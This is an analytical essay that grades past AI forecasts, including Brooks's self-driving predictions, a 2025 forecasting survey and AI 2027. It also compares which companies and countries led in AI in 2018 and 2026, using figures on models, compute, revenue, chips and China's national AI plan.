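Waymo expanded slowly and mostly kept its promises. By August 2025 it had roughly 1,800 cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It planned to double the number of cities in 2026, and in July of that year Brooks believed it would. But by then it had pulled back from driving on freeways after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars helped cause traffic jams lasting hours across the north of San Francisco. Amazon's Zoox ran a much smaller service. According to Brooks, Tesla's taxis all had a person on board or in a car following behind. Nobody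 yet sells a private car that can take its owner anywhere without a driver, which is what most of the early promises were about.

Waymo's service is also the most reasonable place to dispute Brooks's marking. He had predicted that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary stopping places would not exist in a major city before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years early. He then declined to count it and created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but with hidden human help.

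Waymo depends on people. Its cars can ask remote staff what to do, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, but their requests to staff for confirmation piled up, leaving stationary cars blocking the streets. Brooks argues that companies had promised cars that would need no such help, and that the cost of the staff will decide whether the business can be profitable.

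That is a good argument about the economics, but his prediction did not mention remote staff, who advise the car without steering it. The wording gives him a better objection. The stopping places are not quite arbitrary, because Waymo often chooses where to stop and rarely drops Brooks at his own door. He also changed his standard in July 2026, when he agreed to count services with remote staff towards his prediction about 50 cities, which was going to prove correct either way. If the same rule applied to the 2032 entry, the stopping places would be his only remaining defence.

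There is a smaller problem with the entry for the first, more restricted taxi service. The original post predicts it no earlier than 2022, but the 2026 tables list no earlier than 2021, although Brooks says he has not altered the predictions. Both dates were too late if one counts the driverless service Waymo opened to the public in suburban Phoenix in October 2020. To his credit, Brooks publishes most of the facts needed to argue with him.

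Overall, his predictions about self-driving cars were far more accurate than the car companies' predictions. His record is evidence about products that must work almost every time, in public, among people who have not agreed to take part. It is weak evidence about software that can be useful despite making mistakes, where most of the progress since 2018 has occurred.

### Scoring the forecasts for 2025

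A fairer test is to ask many people the same questions in advance and score all their answers, as the open forecasting survey did in early 2025. Its 421 respondents were unusually bullish, and most of them had found the survey through social media or a newsletter about AI. Epoch AI helped analyse their forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
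|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
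| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. It would have been too low even with the right starting figure, because many people assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew about 4.8-fold. The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. This is weak evidence that they forecast badly, since things with a 30% chance happen fairly often.

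### Who expected too little

In October 2026, Todd looked at a wider range of forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had been furthest off over the previous 18 months, while AI experts had done better but also underestimated progress. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. When these leaders promised something within six months, readers who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well.

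Todd, who is more bullish than most, joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect yet on output or employment in the wider economy.

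The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median prediction of more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

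Todd gives two reasons for having underestimated the pace of progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low benchmark scores. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a test on which models score almost nothing may be only a couple of years from being solved. Superforecasters may have had a further disadvantage, because expecting little change usually works well when forecasting world events.

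Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had earlier analyzed a forecasting tournament with cash prizes and also found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

A different choice of forecasts supports the opposite conclusion. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online tracker with no named author, follows what it calls the loudest public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five, of which four had failed. They included Hinton's claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a prediction by Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code in 2025. Five forecasts is a small sample, and loud predictions are more likely to be extreme. Amodei's prediction also fits Todd's rule fairly well, since by May 2026 Claude was writing more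 than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.

Outspoken sceptics have also made wrong predictions. Ed Zitron, a widely quoted critic of the AI industry, said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Luu compares this claim with Meta's accounts. The company's revenue rose 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and 30% in the first half of 2026.

### Forecasts now open

The most detailed optimistic forecast is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At 65%, the transition would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside AI's help with research, they expect slower growth in computing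 power and staff to delay it.

Like Brooks, they are grading their own predictions, but they chose a method that gave a lower score than the 75% they would have got in February by averaging over every prediction. The pace measured in 2025 is evidence about benchmarks and revenue. The step from automated coding to superintelligence depends on whether improvements compound, and scores from 2025 can't settle that.

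Kurzweil still predicts human-level AI in 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has been nearly as consistent. According to AI Impacts, he gave 2028 as his expected date in 2009, stood by it in 2012, and has stayed close to it since. Both predictions predate the transformer, so recent excitement cannot explain them, though neither man could have known in 2012 how human-level AI would come about.

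Brooks remains the sceptic with the most predictions on record. In August 2026, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he wrote that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that people confuse this with the speed of hype or deployment. His rule puts AGI in the late 2030s at the earliest if it needs an idea that nobody has had yet, but sets no such limit if the ideas already exist. His disagreement with Lifland and Kokotajlo is therefore largely the old one about whether deep learning is enough to reach AGI.

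Brooks has also made five new predictions for the decade to 2036. He expects that language models will need a lot of added machinery to keep them under control, that no clear successor to today's artificial neurons will have emerged, and that robots' dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands". A superintelligence in 2029 would make that last prediction less likely to hold. These predictions are less precise than the ones he made in 2018. He plans to keep scoring them himself, and he has not said how dexterous a robot's hand would have to be to prove him wrong.

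## Which companies led

In its 2018 video, the World Economic Forum also asked which companies were ahead in AI. A company can lead by getting the best results, publishing the most notable models, using the most computing power, employing the most researchers or having the most users. Different companies led on different measures in 2018, and that is still true.

The main candidates in 2018 were DeepMind and Google Brain (separate laboratories, both owned by Alphabet), OpenAI, Facebook AI Research, Microsoft and four Chinese companies. Baidu ran China's largest search engine, Tencent its largest messaging service and Alibaba its largest online marketplaces, while SenseTime sold facial recognition.

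### The order in 2018

Different companies led in different areas. DeepMind led in board games and protein structure prediction, OpenAI in Dota 2, and Google in language after BERT appeared in October. Earlier, in January, Alibaba and Microsoft had each beaten the human score on SQuAD, a test of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, as measured by the share of answers that exactly matched a reference answer.

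Epoch AI's database lists 36 notable models from 2018, which its staff chose for reasons such as record results, many citations or historical importance. The table shows how many of these models each company built, its largest listed training run, and its author affiliations at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). The affiliation data come from Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2018 Venue Overview*. A model that two companies built together counts for both.

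| Company | Notable models | Largest listed run (operations) | NeurIPS author affiliations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, including Google Brain | about 10 | 4.8 × 10²⁰, with Facebook | 181 |
| DeepMind | 4 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 125 |
| Facebook | 3 | 8.7 × 10²¹ | outside the top eight |
| Microsoft | 2 | no estimate | 99 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | outside the top eight |
| Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, SenseTime | 0 | none | outside the top eight |

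Google's lead in models is clear, but the smaller counts mean little. IBM also had three models, but two were versions of one design. Epoch AI dates a model by its paper, which puts AlphaZero in December 2017, OpenAI Five in December 2019 and AlphaFold in January 2020. The 2018 count therefore misses three of the systems most discussed that year, and OpenAI's only entry is GPT.

The zeros for the Chinese companies are also a little misleading. Baidu has three entries from December 2017, and SenseTime has some from 2015 and 2016. Epoch AI considers its coverage thorough for language and vision models since 2018 but probably worse in specialised fields. SenseTime also kept quiet about many of its systems, as Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) point out in *Who is leading in AI?*

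Facebook's lead in computing power comes from one image classifier, which it trained on Instagram photographs with 336 processors. OpenAI was probably level with Facebook. The version of OpenAI's Dota system that lost in August 2018 had used about 8 × 10²¹ operations. This estimate is the system's final total, about 6.7 × 10²², divided by eight, because the version that beat the world champions had used eight times as much as the August version.

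Whether DeepMind was ahead of both depends on what counts as training. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training AlphaGo Zero took 1.6 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI now puts the figure at 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 250 times lower, probably because it leaves out the computing that generated the practice games. By OpenAI's method, DeepMind had the largest training run of anyone.

Large American companies led in conference papers. Google (2018) announced that its staff had co-authored nearly 100 of the papers at NeurIPS, about a tenth of the 1,009 accepted, and that more than 400 employees were attending, several times OpenAI's entire staff. Microsoft reported that over 130 of its researchers were taking part. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2018 Venue Overview* lists 166 author affiliations for Google, 119 for DeepMind and 53 for Microsoft at ICML that summer. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based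 on Publications* (2023) found that Google had produced nearly one in seven of industry's AI papers over a longer period.

Ranking the companies by citations per author gives quite a different order. Cottier and colleagues found yearly averages for 2010 to 2023 of 96 citations per author for OpenAI, 47 for DeepMind, 37 for SenseTime and 26 for Microsoft. OpenAI had published 163 papers, the fewest of the 23 companies they compared, and averaged 31 authors a year.

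The average for such a small laboratory is easily distorted. OpenAI's figure was 163 citations per author before Cottier and colleagues added papers that were missing from their source. They also had to remove a reprint of the AlexNet paper, with over 18,000 citations, which was listed under OpenAI in the source because Sutskever worked there by then. Epoch AI's model table still lists part of a December 2014 paper under OpenAI, a year before the laboratory existed.

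By products in use, Google and Tencent were far ahead of OpenAI, which sold nothing until 2020. Google Translate had over 500 million users, and Tencent's WeChat had about a billion accounts. Investors valued SenseTime at more than $4.5 billion in 2018, which made it the world's most valuable AI start-up.

### AGI as a stated aim

Of these organisations, DeepMind and OpenAI were the most open about wanting to build AGI. DeepMind's motto was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, and on an ICML sponsor page it described its work as "general-purpose learning algorithms". Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook's AI laboratory, also wanted human-level AI, but he disliked the term AGI because he considered human intelligence specialised. Microsoft and the Chinese companies mostly presented AI as a way to improve their products.

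OpenAI set out its aim in a Charter published in April 2018. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) concluded that the company was "all-in on AGI". In the Charter, OpenAI accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity and promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for everyone's benefit. It also committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe.

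OpenAI's most unusual commitment was to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI feared a race in the late stages of AGI development that would leave no time for precautions.

This left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was, and the details were to be worked out case by case. The promise was also in tension with another part of the Charter, which said OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. Staying at the front to gain influence adds to the race that OpenAI feared. OpenAI could reply that others would race anyway, and that it is better to have a careful company in front than a careless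 one. That argument is reasonable if the company stays careful under commercial pressure, but nobody could know in 2018 whether OpenAI would.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* repeated the promise to step aside for a rival in 2023 and mentioned a cap on shareholders' returns as a further safeguard. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The new principles it published in April 2026 no longer mention the promise, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. OpenAI never applied the promise to Anthropic, the most obvious candidate.

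### Open publishing and its decline

The Charter also committed OpenAI to providing public goods, which in 2018 included publishing most of its research. The other large Western laboratories also published most of their research, partly because the researchers they wanted to hire expected to publish. This openness made it easy for laboratories to catch up with each other. OpenAI built GPT on Google's transformer, and four months later Google overtook GPT with BERT.

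Cottier and colleagues measured how far such ideas spread by tracing 26 techniques from industry that developers had used in the ten largest publicly documented language models up to June 2023. The ten models used Google's techniques 55 times in total, OpenAI's 19 times and those of Meta (formerly Facebook) 13 times. Cottier and colleagues concede that their choice of techniques was somewhat arbitrary. Leaving out one of them would put Meta ahead of OpenAI, but Google would still lead whichever one was left out. Three of the ten models were Chinese, from Baidu, Huawei and the server maker Inspur, so Google's published research had helped its foreign competitors too.

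In 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3's design in detail, but did not release the model. By October 2021, Inspur and the Israeli company AI21 Labs had each trained a language model using slightly more computing power than GPT-3. Using that much compute did not guarantee that their models were as good as GPT-3.

OpenAI had already begun to limit what it released. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November. The GPT-4 Technical Report, published in 2023, omitted the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI had predicted in its Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, but the report also gave competition as a reason.

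Other companies became more secretive too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which 80 were released without their training code and only four with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their most demanding models.

Secrecy does not seem to have delayed competitors much in the case of reasoning models. OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained o1, yet DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, about four months later. Google had also taken about four months to follow GPT, whose full method OpenAI had published. This is only one case, and competitors at least knew from o1 that the approach worked before they spent money on it. DeepSeek then published its own method and the model's weights, so others could follow.

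### Four changes after 2018

New funding was the first thing to change OpenAI's position. In its Charter, OpenAI had anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources", and in March 2019 the nonprofit set up a company that could take investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-2 in early 2019 took 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, and training GPT-3 in 2020, 15 months later, took 3.1 × 10²³, about 160 times as many. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the largest known training run.

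In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei, who had co-written OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute, and Kaplan, who had led the work on scaling laws. With founders this experienced, the company didn't need years of publications to become a leading developer. Its Claude 2, from July 2023, used about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and was the third-largest known training run, according to Cottier and colleagues. Anthropic was too new to appear in their figures on papers and citations.

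Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind in April 2023. Until then, DeepMind had operated with considerable independence, and the two laboratories had competed for computing power. That December, the merged laboratory released Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, more than twice as many as GPT-4. Google had published the most important ideas behind language models, but it regained the lead in training compute from OpenAI only after the merger.

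The fourth change was the rise of new Chinese developers. DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund set up in 2023, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 processors, with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute. R1, built on V3, briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Cottier and colleagues had reported in December 2023 that leading Chinese laboratories were well behind American ones in research impact. Their list of 23 companies included Xerox and Netflix but not DeepSeek, which had hardly published anything yet. They warned that Chinese companies could increase their computing quickly, though DeepSeek caught up mostly by using less of it.

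Meta fell back over the same period. It has produced 86 notable models since 2014, more than any company except Google, which has produced 191, but only three of Meta's came in 2025. Its largest training runs had always been smaller than the leader's, at least six times smaller in Cottier and colleagues' data, which run to 2023.

### The order in 2026

The latest figures still put different companies first:

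| Measure | Order |
|---|---|
| Arena ratings, March 2026 | Anthropic first with 1,503 points; xAI 8 points behind; Google 9; OpenAI 22; Alibaba 54; DeepSeek 79 |
| Notable models, 2025 | OpenAI 19; Google 12; Alibaba 11; Anthropic 7; xAI 5 |
| Largest known training run | xAI 5 × 10²⁶; OpenAI 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Computing power in use, end of 2025 (H100 chips or equivalent) | OpenAI 1.7 million; Google DeepMind 1.6 million; Anthropic 1.2 million; Meta 1.0 million; xAI 0.6 million |
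| Staff, 2025 | Google DeepMind well ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Revenue, August 2026 | OpenAI, with Anthropic close behind |

The Arena ratings, which Stanford HAI reports, come from people who compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. As in chess, a lead of d points means that the higher-rated model should win a fraction

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the comparisons. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI works out at 53%, and its 79-point lead over DeepSeek at 61%. A user who tried each model a few times would hardly notice the first difference.

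Harder tests separate the models better, but they don't always rank them in the same order. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with the standard harness. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with the other harness, but Fable has no score with that one. The leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so outsiders can't be certain which laboratory has the best model.

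The figures for computing power are from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may well have been ahead of OpenAI. The estimates do not cover Chinese companies. xAI (now SpaceXAI) has the least total computing power of the five but the largest known training run, because it put an unusually large share of its chips into one model.

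Ranking companies by the chips they own gives yet another order. Google owns the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But it uses many of them for other purposes or rents them out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists Google among the companies that OpenAI and Anthropic rent from, so Google earns money from its rivals' growth.

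The staff comparison is rough. Its source, Epoch AI's *AI companies* (2025), explains that OpenAI's total includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. Correcting for this would probably widen Google DeepMind's lead in researchers.

OpenAI has the most-used product of the three newest leaders, with around a billion people using its services by September 2026. Anthropic has fewer users but nearly as much revenue. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts the two companies' combined revenue at a yearly rate of $105 billion in August 2026. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much as those two, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The Chinese companies are much closer in ability. In computer security, the best model with public weights, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed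 models.

### Who could have picked the leaders in 2018

On most of these measures, the leaders of 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A 2018 ranking by papers or notable models would have put Google among the leaders, but OpenAI below Microsoft and probably IBM. Someone judging by users or market value might have picked Tencent or SenseTime, neither of which is among the twenty organisations with the most notable models in 2025.

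Training compute was a better guide because it put OpenAI near the top when the laboratory was still tiny, but it also ranked Facebook highly. Citations per researcher did the same for both companies, and would have ranked SenseTime highly as well.

DeepMind and OpenAI both stated that they aimed to build AGI, but that aim alone would have been a poor guide to which companies would lead. In 2017 the researcher Seth Baum counted 45 projects working towards AGI, and most of them never came close to leading. DeepMind and OpenAI stood out because they also had some of the largest training runs in the world. An observer in 2018 could have checked for both the aim and the training runs, and would have found few other organisations with both. But it is easy to find a test that works once the winners are known, and there were good reasons at the time to doubt OpenAI, a nonprofit with no product and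 no obvious way to pay for ever-larger runs.

Anthropic and DeepSeek did not exist in 2018, so no one could have identified them from any measure of companies that year. Anthropic's founders were already at OpenAI, so an observer who focused on people rather than companies could have predicted fairly well. There was no comparable sign of DeepSeek. Alibaba existed but had no notable models in 2018, and it came third in 2025.

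Baidu's case shows that research results alone were not enough to lead. Its three entries in Epoch AI's database for December 2017 come from a study by Joel Hestness and colleagues, who found that errors in language, speech and image recognition fell predictably as training data grew. OpenAI published its scaling laws more than two years later. Yet by Epoch AI's figures, Baidu did not train a model on the scale of GPT-3 until December 2021, a year and a half after OpenAI.

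## Which countries led

Most people who discussed which countries led in AI in 2018 had the United States and China in mind. Kai-Fu Lee argued in his book *AI Superpowers* that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of application, and that this favoured China. In March 2018, Jeffrey Ding of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute compared the available statistics and put China's AI capability at about half of America's.

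### Lee's case for China

Lee counted only one real breakthrough in AI's 62 years, deep learning, and did not assume another would come soon. Without one, the profits would go to whoever applied deep learning in the most industries, which takes many competent engineers and only a few brilliant scientists. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, the transcript of a talk about the book, he said that Americans outnumbered Chinese ten to one among the thousand or so "super experts", but that China had more of the top hundred thousand people and far more of the top million.

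Lee considered data China's most important advantage. He estimated that a Chinese company had three to four times as many users as a similar American one, and that each user did three to four times as much by phone, from hiring bicycles to paying taxes. Multiplying those estimates gives 9 to 16 times as much data, and Lee put the figure at ten. He also thought that "gladiatorial" Chinese entrepreneurs had learned to compete harder than those in Silicon Valley. In his view, the government helped mainly by setting a tone. He knew of no central government money attached to its AI plan, but banks bought more software from his companies after reading it.

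His firm invested only in China, so he had an interest in this conclusion. But he also told the audience that another breakthrough was possible, and that the United States would then probably lead.

The argument about data was weaker than it sounded. Records of payments and bicycle rides help a company approve loans or target advertisements, but are of little use for most other problems. Counting users by country also leaves out American companies' foreign customers. Facebook alone had over two billion users, more than China's population. Extra data also brings diminishing returns. In the formula DeepMind later fitted for language models, ten times as much text removes slightly less than half of the error that more text can remove.

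### China's plan of July 2017

China's State Council, its cabinet, had published a national AI plan in July 2017. Two professors who advised on it called AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials. The plan, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives in English, sets these targets:

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
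| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, and a world lead in some technologies | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion RMB (about $150 billion) | Over 10 trillion RMB |

The State Council claimed that China led the world in speech and image recognition. But it admitted that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

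*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) argued that China's national AI plan mostly formalised what companies and local governments were already doing. The city of Tianjin, for example, had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) likewise said that China's technology giants had invested heavily long before the government set any targets, and that the bureaucracy was only now "lurching into motion". American commentary, by contrast, often treated the plan as the start of a centrally directed campaign.

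According to official figures, China's core AI industry passed 500 billion RMB in 2022, well ahead of the 2025 target. This is weak evidence of success, because the government sets the target and decides which companies count as AI. The technological targets are even vaguer.

### Ding's index

To give each country a single score, Ding chose four drivers of AI progress (hardware, data, research and the commercial sector) and found one or more statistics for each, expressed as a share of the world total. He averaged the statistics within each driver, then averaged the four results with equal weight.

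| Driver | What Ding counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor market share; funding for makers of FPGAs, a kind of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in them, 2012–2016; start-up funding, 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
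| **Overall** | | **17** | **33** |

The index let him test the view of Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, that data mattered more than everything else. Ding calculated that data would have to be over four times as important as each of the other drivers for China to draw level. The exact figure is higher. If data has weight w and the other drivers have weight 1, the totals are equal when

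48.5 + 20w = 124.6 + 5.5w

which gives w ≈ 5.2. Ding's lower figure comes from rounding partway through the calculation.

A bigger problem is that the index measures inputs such as phones, chips and money rather than what anyone's AI could do. Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018) treated a share of these inputs as a measure of quality. Hardly anybody believed that other countries had half of the world's AI capability, but the scores gave them that share, largely because three-quarters of mobile phone users live outside China and the United States.

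Ding described the index as a first attempt and said that the exact numbers mattered less than their relative sizes. The index was still useful in 2018 because it made people state how much weight they gave to data. Ding told Axios that some of the rhetoric about China's advances was "overblown".

### Why the counts disagreed

In 2018, people could find statistics to support almost any view of which country led in AI. Investment figures, most of which Ding collected, differ the most. One Chinese institute counted $17.2 billion for American AI companies from 2012 to 2016 and $2.6 billion for Chinese ones. A report that Tencent helped to write gave $14.8 billion and $9.6 billion. The research firm CB Insights put China ahead in 2017, with 48% of the world's funding for AI start-ups against America's 38%.

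Part of the difference comes from how each source defined an AI company, and part from timing. China's share of start-up funding quadrupled in a year, from 11.3% in 2016, which makes it a poor measure of the country's lasting strength. If Ding had used the 2016 figure instead of the one for 2017, China's overall score would have been 14 instead of 17.

The differences among the other counts follow a clearer pattern, with America's lead growing as the standard for inclusion rises. Tencent counted 78,700 AI researchers in the United States and 39,200 in China, a ratio of two to one. But about half of those in the United States had more than ten years' experience, compared with a quarter of those in China, so the ratio among experienced researchers was four to one. Among Lee's super experts, it was ten to one.

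Papers show the same pattern. By 2014, China had passed the United States in the number of articles on deep learning. But at the selective AAAI conference in 2015, the United States had 48.4% of the presentations and China 20.5%. In citations, China was behind both the United States and Britain. Its share of AAAI presentations had grown, however, from 12.1% in 2010.

China was close to the United States in supercomputers but far behind in chips. In June 2017, China had 159 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States had 168. But China had only 4% of the semiconductor market, against America's 50%. Four of the ten largest American chip companies specialised in graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, while none of China's ten largest did. Ding's index leaves this out, so it probably understates how far behind China was in the hardware that mattered most.

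### What the Forum and Congress heard

Lee made much the same case in the Forum's video, according to 33rd Square. Another speaker, Jennifer Zhu Scott of the investment firm Radian Partners, thought Chinese developers tended to aim for short-term gains, while Americans were more willing to pay for long-term research. Her view fits Lee's description, but it favours the United States if important discoveries are still to come.

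At the House hearing, Representative Debbie Lesko of Arizona asked which countries were the major players. Brockman replied that the United States "ranks possibly top of the list", and mentioned heavy investment in China and Europe. He thought staying ahead depended mostly on talent, and that America was doing well at attracting it. Bill Foster attributed the country's dominance to immigrants. Lee saw this as a strength that China could not easily copy, though he thought the share of Chinese students who stayed in America had fallen from about 80% to 40%, figures he said were not exact.

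The figures in the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology were also poor. The committee's chairman, Lamar Smith, said that by some accounts China was investing $7 billion in AI through 2030, while the Pentagon's unclassified AI spending had been "only $600 million" in 2016. Spread over twelve years, $7 billion is slightly less than $600 million a year. Neither figure included private companies, which did most of the spending in America, and China's was hard to reconcile with Tianjin's $5 billion fund.

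### Britain and Canada

Brockman also pointed out that DeepMind was in London. Britain had only 8.2% of the AAAI presentations in 2015, slightly less than Australia, but its papers were influential. Canada played an even larger part in the field's history. Sutskever and his colleagues built AlexNet at the University of Toronto, where Hinton taught, and Sutton worked in Alberta. In 2017 Canada announced one of the first national AI strategies, with C$125 million for research.

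Britain and Canada were better at producing ideas and researchers than at keeping ownership of the results. Google bought Hinton's small company in 2013 and DeepMind in 2014, so DeepMind's work can be counted as British by location or American by ownership. Location may matter most to a government that wants jobs and expertise, but ownership matters more for control of the computing power and the finished models. Google DeepMind still has its headquarters in London, but none of the companies that led in 2026 is British- or Canadian-owned.

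### The gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI reports that every model to lead its Capabilities Index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models reached the same scores seven months later on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

The gap in time seems to have shortened in 2026. Epoch AI found in May that the best models with public weights, most of them Chinese, had been four months behind the best closed models since January. This compares open and closed models, not countries, but China cannot be further behind than its own open models are. The gap in ability, however, had hardly changed. It was about 8 points, while the earlier gap of seven months was almost 9 points at the 2024 and 2025 pace of roughly 15 points a year. Most of the apparent catching-up may therefore only mean that the leading models were improving faster, so that a similar gap in ability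 amounted to fewer months.

The two countries look closer in Stanford's AI Index. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had an Arena rating of 1,464 in March 2026, 39 points behind Anthropic's best. Many reports described this as a gap of 2.7%. The percentage means very little, because Arena ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any prediction about which model users prefer. A 39-point lead predicts that users will prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record.

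The AI Index lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025 (Caixin Global, 2026). The previous year's figures were 40 and 15. China led in AI publications and installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, which supports Lee's view that it would be good at applying technology. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, far more than into Chinese AI, but that comparison excludes state money, which matters more in China.

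Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, considers the number of strong Chinese developers more important than how any one of them ranks. The United States has three leading developers at the frontier, while China has dozens of capable laboratories that take turns in the lead. China's position is therefore less vulnerable to one company's failure, although its laboratories all share a small supply of chips.

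### Chips, power and export controls

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the size of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat the buildings could remove, and therefore how much power their computers could draw. They then used sales figures for Huawei's chips to infer which chips were inside. Their estimate was about 113,000 working chips, equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000).

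Cottier and Bye estimate that the Chinese site has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The share is about 5% if Colossus 2 has the 1.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI gives elsewhere. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, the Chinese site would need about seven months to repeat Grok 4's training, and Colossus 2 would need twelve days. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed this site's capacity.

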